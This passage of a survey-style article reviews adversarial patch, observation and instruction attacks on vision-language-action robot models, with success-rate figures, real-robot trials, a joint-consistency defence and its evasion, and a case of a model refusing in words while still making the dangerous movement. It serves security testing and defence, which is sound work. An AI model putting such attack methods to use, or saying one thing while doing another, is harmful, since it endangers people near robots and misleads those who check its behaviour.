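Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, restricted the attacker's view of the task instead. The attacker sees only the first frames and must then choose one patch for the rest of the run. OpenVLA completed 41% of its tasks when the attacker had seen 10 frames and 19% when the attacker had seen 30. Seeing 40 frames made no further difference. The tasks can last 220 to 520 steps, so the attacker doesn't need to see most of a run. Blurring or compressing the images hardly helped the robot.

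This attacker knows less about the future than the earlier ones but more about the model than someone with query access. The method uses the model's gradients and its attention maps, which show how strongly the model links each word to each part of the image. The studies can't all be ranked on a single scale of attacker knowledge, so a threat model has to state separately what the attacker knows about the model and what they know about the situation in which the robot will work.

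### Patches made on somebody else's model

An attacker may also build the patch on a public model and hope that it works on a private one. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenVLA in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, without using the target model to build the patch. Their targets included several versions of OpenVLA-oft, which is derived from OpenVLA but fine-tuned with a different procedure. The success rate fell from 98% to 6% for the version trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, and from an average of 97% to 43.5% for the versions trained on one group each.

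The patch must disturb features that both models share. Lu and colleagues found that a single linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in the target's visual features from OpenVLA's. They proved that a large enough disturbance to one model's features must also disturb the other's, if such a formula has a small enough error and preserves every direction of change. The proof covers only the features, so it doesn't show that the robot will fail.

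Against π0, which has a different design and different training data, their patch reduced success only from 92% to 86%. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much larger effect, which suggests that a robot may not be fairly safe just because its model has no public relative. Patches built on FastWAM, which belongs to a family of models that also predict how the scene will change, reduced π0's success from 93% to about 25%. A patch of random colours in the same place left it at 76%.

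The patch's position explains part of the difference. Liu, Lin and colleagues laid the patch under the object the robot had to pick up. When they put the same patches at three fixed spots on the table, π0 still completed between 50% and 83% of its tasks. They also rebuilt the method of Lu and colleagues on FastWAM and placed the resulting patch under the object, which reduced π0's success to 49%. The earlier figure of 86% therefore partly reflected the public model and patch position used in that test, and was weaker evidence about π0 than it seemed.

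This attacker needs to know where the object will be, but not how the target model works. In tasks with two objects, the robot succeeded in only 7 to 10 of 300 runs when the patch was moved under the second object. In about nine out of ten failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the attacker could choose which object to disrupt.

| What the attacker knows | Target | Success without a patch | Success under attack |
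|---|---|---|---|
| the target model's internals | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% |
| only the actions it returns | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 14% |
| its internals, but only 30 frames of the task | OpenVLA | not reported | 19% |
| a public relative of the target | OpenVLA-oft, all tasks | 98% | 6% |
| an unrelated public model | π0 | 92% | 86% |
| an unrelated public model and the object's position | π0 | 93% | 24–26% |

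All these results come from simulation, and the tests differ in patch size and position. In one of Lu and colleagues' transfer tests, enlarging the patch from 3% to 10% of the image was enough to reduce the robot's success rate from 80% to 21%. Some of the results that Han and colleagues and Lu and colleagues label "physical" are also simulator tests, using patches made on a model trained on recordings of real robots. These patches did less damage. The 6% in the table became 40%, for example, so a difference in training data weakens the attack somewhat.

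### Learning the target from recordings

An attacker might have only recordings of the robot at work, without access to its model or a related one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests this case on smaller controllers trained to respect safety limits, not on vision-language-action models. The attacker learns from 20 recorded runs how the robot moves and which states it avoids, and trains a substitute controller. The attacker then uses the substitute to compute false observations and feeds them to the real controller. The attack needs no extra queries to the target, but it does need a practice environment that matches the task.

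In one simulated task, a car had to stay within a corridor and below a speed limit. The number of steps out of 300 on which it broke these rules rose from 0.1 to 257 at the attack's largest budget, but only to 1.9 at the smallest. Across five tasks with three budgets each, the attack did more harm than random errors of the same size in 12 of 15 cases.

Recordings of another controller doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target, which limits how much a company can protect itself by keeping its own recordings secret. Publishing spoiled recordings didn't reliably help either. It weakened the attack in most tests of one drone task, but in another it made the attack up to 25 times as harmful.

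Changing the controller itself helped more. Training it with a penalty like the one Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced reduced violations in one car task from 97 per run to fewer than one, but in a drone task it halved the reward the controller earned without an attack.

### Trials on real robots

Wang, Han and colleagues mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in the workspace of a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in the other. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary picture of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from having an unfamiliar object in view.

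Han and colleagues showed their patch to another robot arm, a Franka, while the arm was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The effect can therefore survive printing and real lighting, and the attacker can switch it on and off, though one demonstration doesn't show how reliably. Liu, Lin and colleagues also report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot.

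The attack learned from recordings made a small wheeled robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without the attack and all five with random errors. When the attacker could use the real controller's gradients, the robot left the track in all five runs. But the attacker changed the 130 numbers that the robot computes from its camera and motion sensors. The experiment therefore shows what someone could do from inside the robot's software, but not whether a printed pattern in front of the camera could have the same effect.

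### When full knowledge is the right assumption

These results support the secure control theorists' view on knowledge of the network itself. Withholding the weights often changed the outcome only a little, because the attacker could use queries, a related public model or a set of recordings instead. A manufacturer who assumes that nobody knows the model may therefore be relying on secrecy it never fully had. The only large gap in the table, for π0, shrank within a year when another group tried a different public model and a better position.

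The critics have a stronger case where the defender creates the secret and can replace it, as with a cryptographic key, the secret filter described by Anand and colleagues, or a lidar's random pulse timing. If a key leaks, the operator can issue another. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design except the key. For a robot, this means assuming that the attacker knows the network and the detector but not the current keys.

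Knowledge of the situation lies in between. A warehouse robot that picks the same box from the same shelf every day gives an attacker time to find the best place for a patch. For a robot in a stranger's home, the tester might place patches at random and report the average result and, separately, the result for the worst position. The studies above support this division for patches, but there is less evidence here for attacks on other sensors. *Phantom Menace* (2026) examines physical sensor attacks on vision-language-action models, including projected light and laser interference. An attacker who dazzles a camera needs to know about the camera and the line of sight, but not which network processes the images.

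### Checking the picture against the robot's joints

A patch can change what a model perceives but not the arm's actual position, which joint sensors measure without a camera. Wang, Li and Xu (November 2026) based a defence on this fact in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They had noticed that patches that work across many tasks tend to disturb the model's perception of the robot itself. Some of these patches resemble a second robot arm, and others make the real arm hard to recognise.

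The defence uses the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to compute which parts of the image the arm should occupy. It then divides the image into cells and compares the model's internal features in each cell with those that the arm and the background normally produce. This gives each cell a share πₖ of the evidence for a robot, and the shares add up to 1. The mismatch is

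D = √( Σ πₖ dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell that the arm should occupy. If 90% of the evidence lies where the arm should be and 10% lies on a patch eight cells away, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells. When D exceeds a threshold, the program finds the cells outside the arm's region that contribute most to it, and removes them from the model's calculation until D is small enough or it reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

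In LIBERO, seven kinds of patch reduced OpenVLA's success rates to between 0 and 10%. The defence raised them to between 42% and 75%, depending on the task group, close to OpenVLA's normal performance. It hardly changed the results when there was no attack. A real WidowX arm successfully put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

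Wang, Li and Xu also inserted a picture of a second robot arm into the images. Most detectors that used only the images did little better than chance, because nothing about the picture looked artificial. The joint check still detected it in most cases.

The defence relies on trustworthy joint readings. An attacker inside the robot's network who can falsify both the images and the joint readings could make them agree, much like the attacker who shifts a whole scene and adjusts the gyroscope to match. Wang, Li and Xu also concede that a patch might change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. The patches that Liu, Lin and colleagues placed under objects could do this, since they mainly disrupted the handling of one object. The defence's tests did not include these patches, projected light or lasers.

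### Stealth without a model of the plant

In research on vision-language-action models, a stealthy patch usually means one that looks natural to people. Han and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, and scored them with six measures of visual quality. In secure control, an attack is stealthy if it keeps the residual, the difference between predicted and measured sensor readings, below a threshold. Robots run by vision-language-action models usually have no residual, because no state equation predicts the robot's next image, so this rule excludes no attacks.

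The statistical definition of stealth can still apply, because it only compares what the robot normally records with what it records under attack. Whether an attack counts as stealthy then depends on where the robot works. A simple comparison with yesterday's photograph would reveal any new patch, however natural it looked, in a factory cell where the table always looks the same, but the same patch might be impossible to tell from normal clutter in a kitchen where boxes and magazines come and go. People may also notice the robot's behaviour before they notice the patch, especially if the arm freezes whenever the patch is on the table.

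The tester can use a consistency check in place of the residual. The tester defines a stealthy attack as one that keeps D below the alarm threshold, assumes the attacker knows exactly how the check works, and searches for the most harmful stealthy attack. Wang, Li and Xu tried a version of this by adding D to the attacker's objective. Patches that did serious harm were easy to detect, and those that evaded detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they adapted only one older attack and tested it on one group of tasks with OpenVLA. An attack designed from the start to mislead the model about objects might do more harm without being detected.

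### Whether language needs its own threat model

The patch attacks leave the robot's instruction unchanged, but the instruction is also an input, and some attackers can change it or add to it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attacks and 61 defences, and classifies each attack by the first point at which the attacker makes information untrustworthy. It lists user instructions, sensors and the meaning of things in the robot's surroundings as separate entry points.

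An attacker could label a box "throw this away". The camera would record the label correctly and the network would read it correctly, but the robot would mistake it for a command from its owner. A limit on sensor errors can't restrict this attack, because it causes none. An anomaly detector for the joints or the camera would also have nothing abnormal to detect.

The size of a change to an instruction is also a poor measure of its effect on meaning. *SABER* (2026), which Han and colleagues cite, attacks these models with a limited number of changes to the instruction. A tester can count these changes, as with altered pixels, but adding "not" reverses an instruction, while a complete rewording may preserve its meaning. A useful limit would be based on what the attacker could plausibly say, and to whom.

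The criterion of success also changes when the user is the attacker, because the attack then succeeds if the robot does what it is told, whereas a patch attack succeeds if the robot fails to do so. A model may also refuse in words while still producing the dangerous movement, a mismatch for which Liu, Guo and colleagues cite *BadRobot*. A test that scores only the model's answers would miss this mismatch, as would a benchmark like LIBERO, which counts a completed instruction as a success.

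Language therefore needs its own threat model, which can have the same five entries as the others. Under access, testers should state which words reach the robot (the owner's, a visitor's or those printed on a parcel) and which of them count as commands. Under knowledge, they should state whether the attacker can rehearse on the same model. They should define the goal and the criterion of success in terms of the robot's movements and their consequences. Under the limit, they should state which instructions the attacker could give without the owner stopping the robot.
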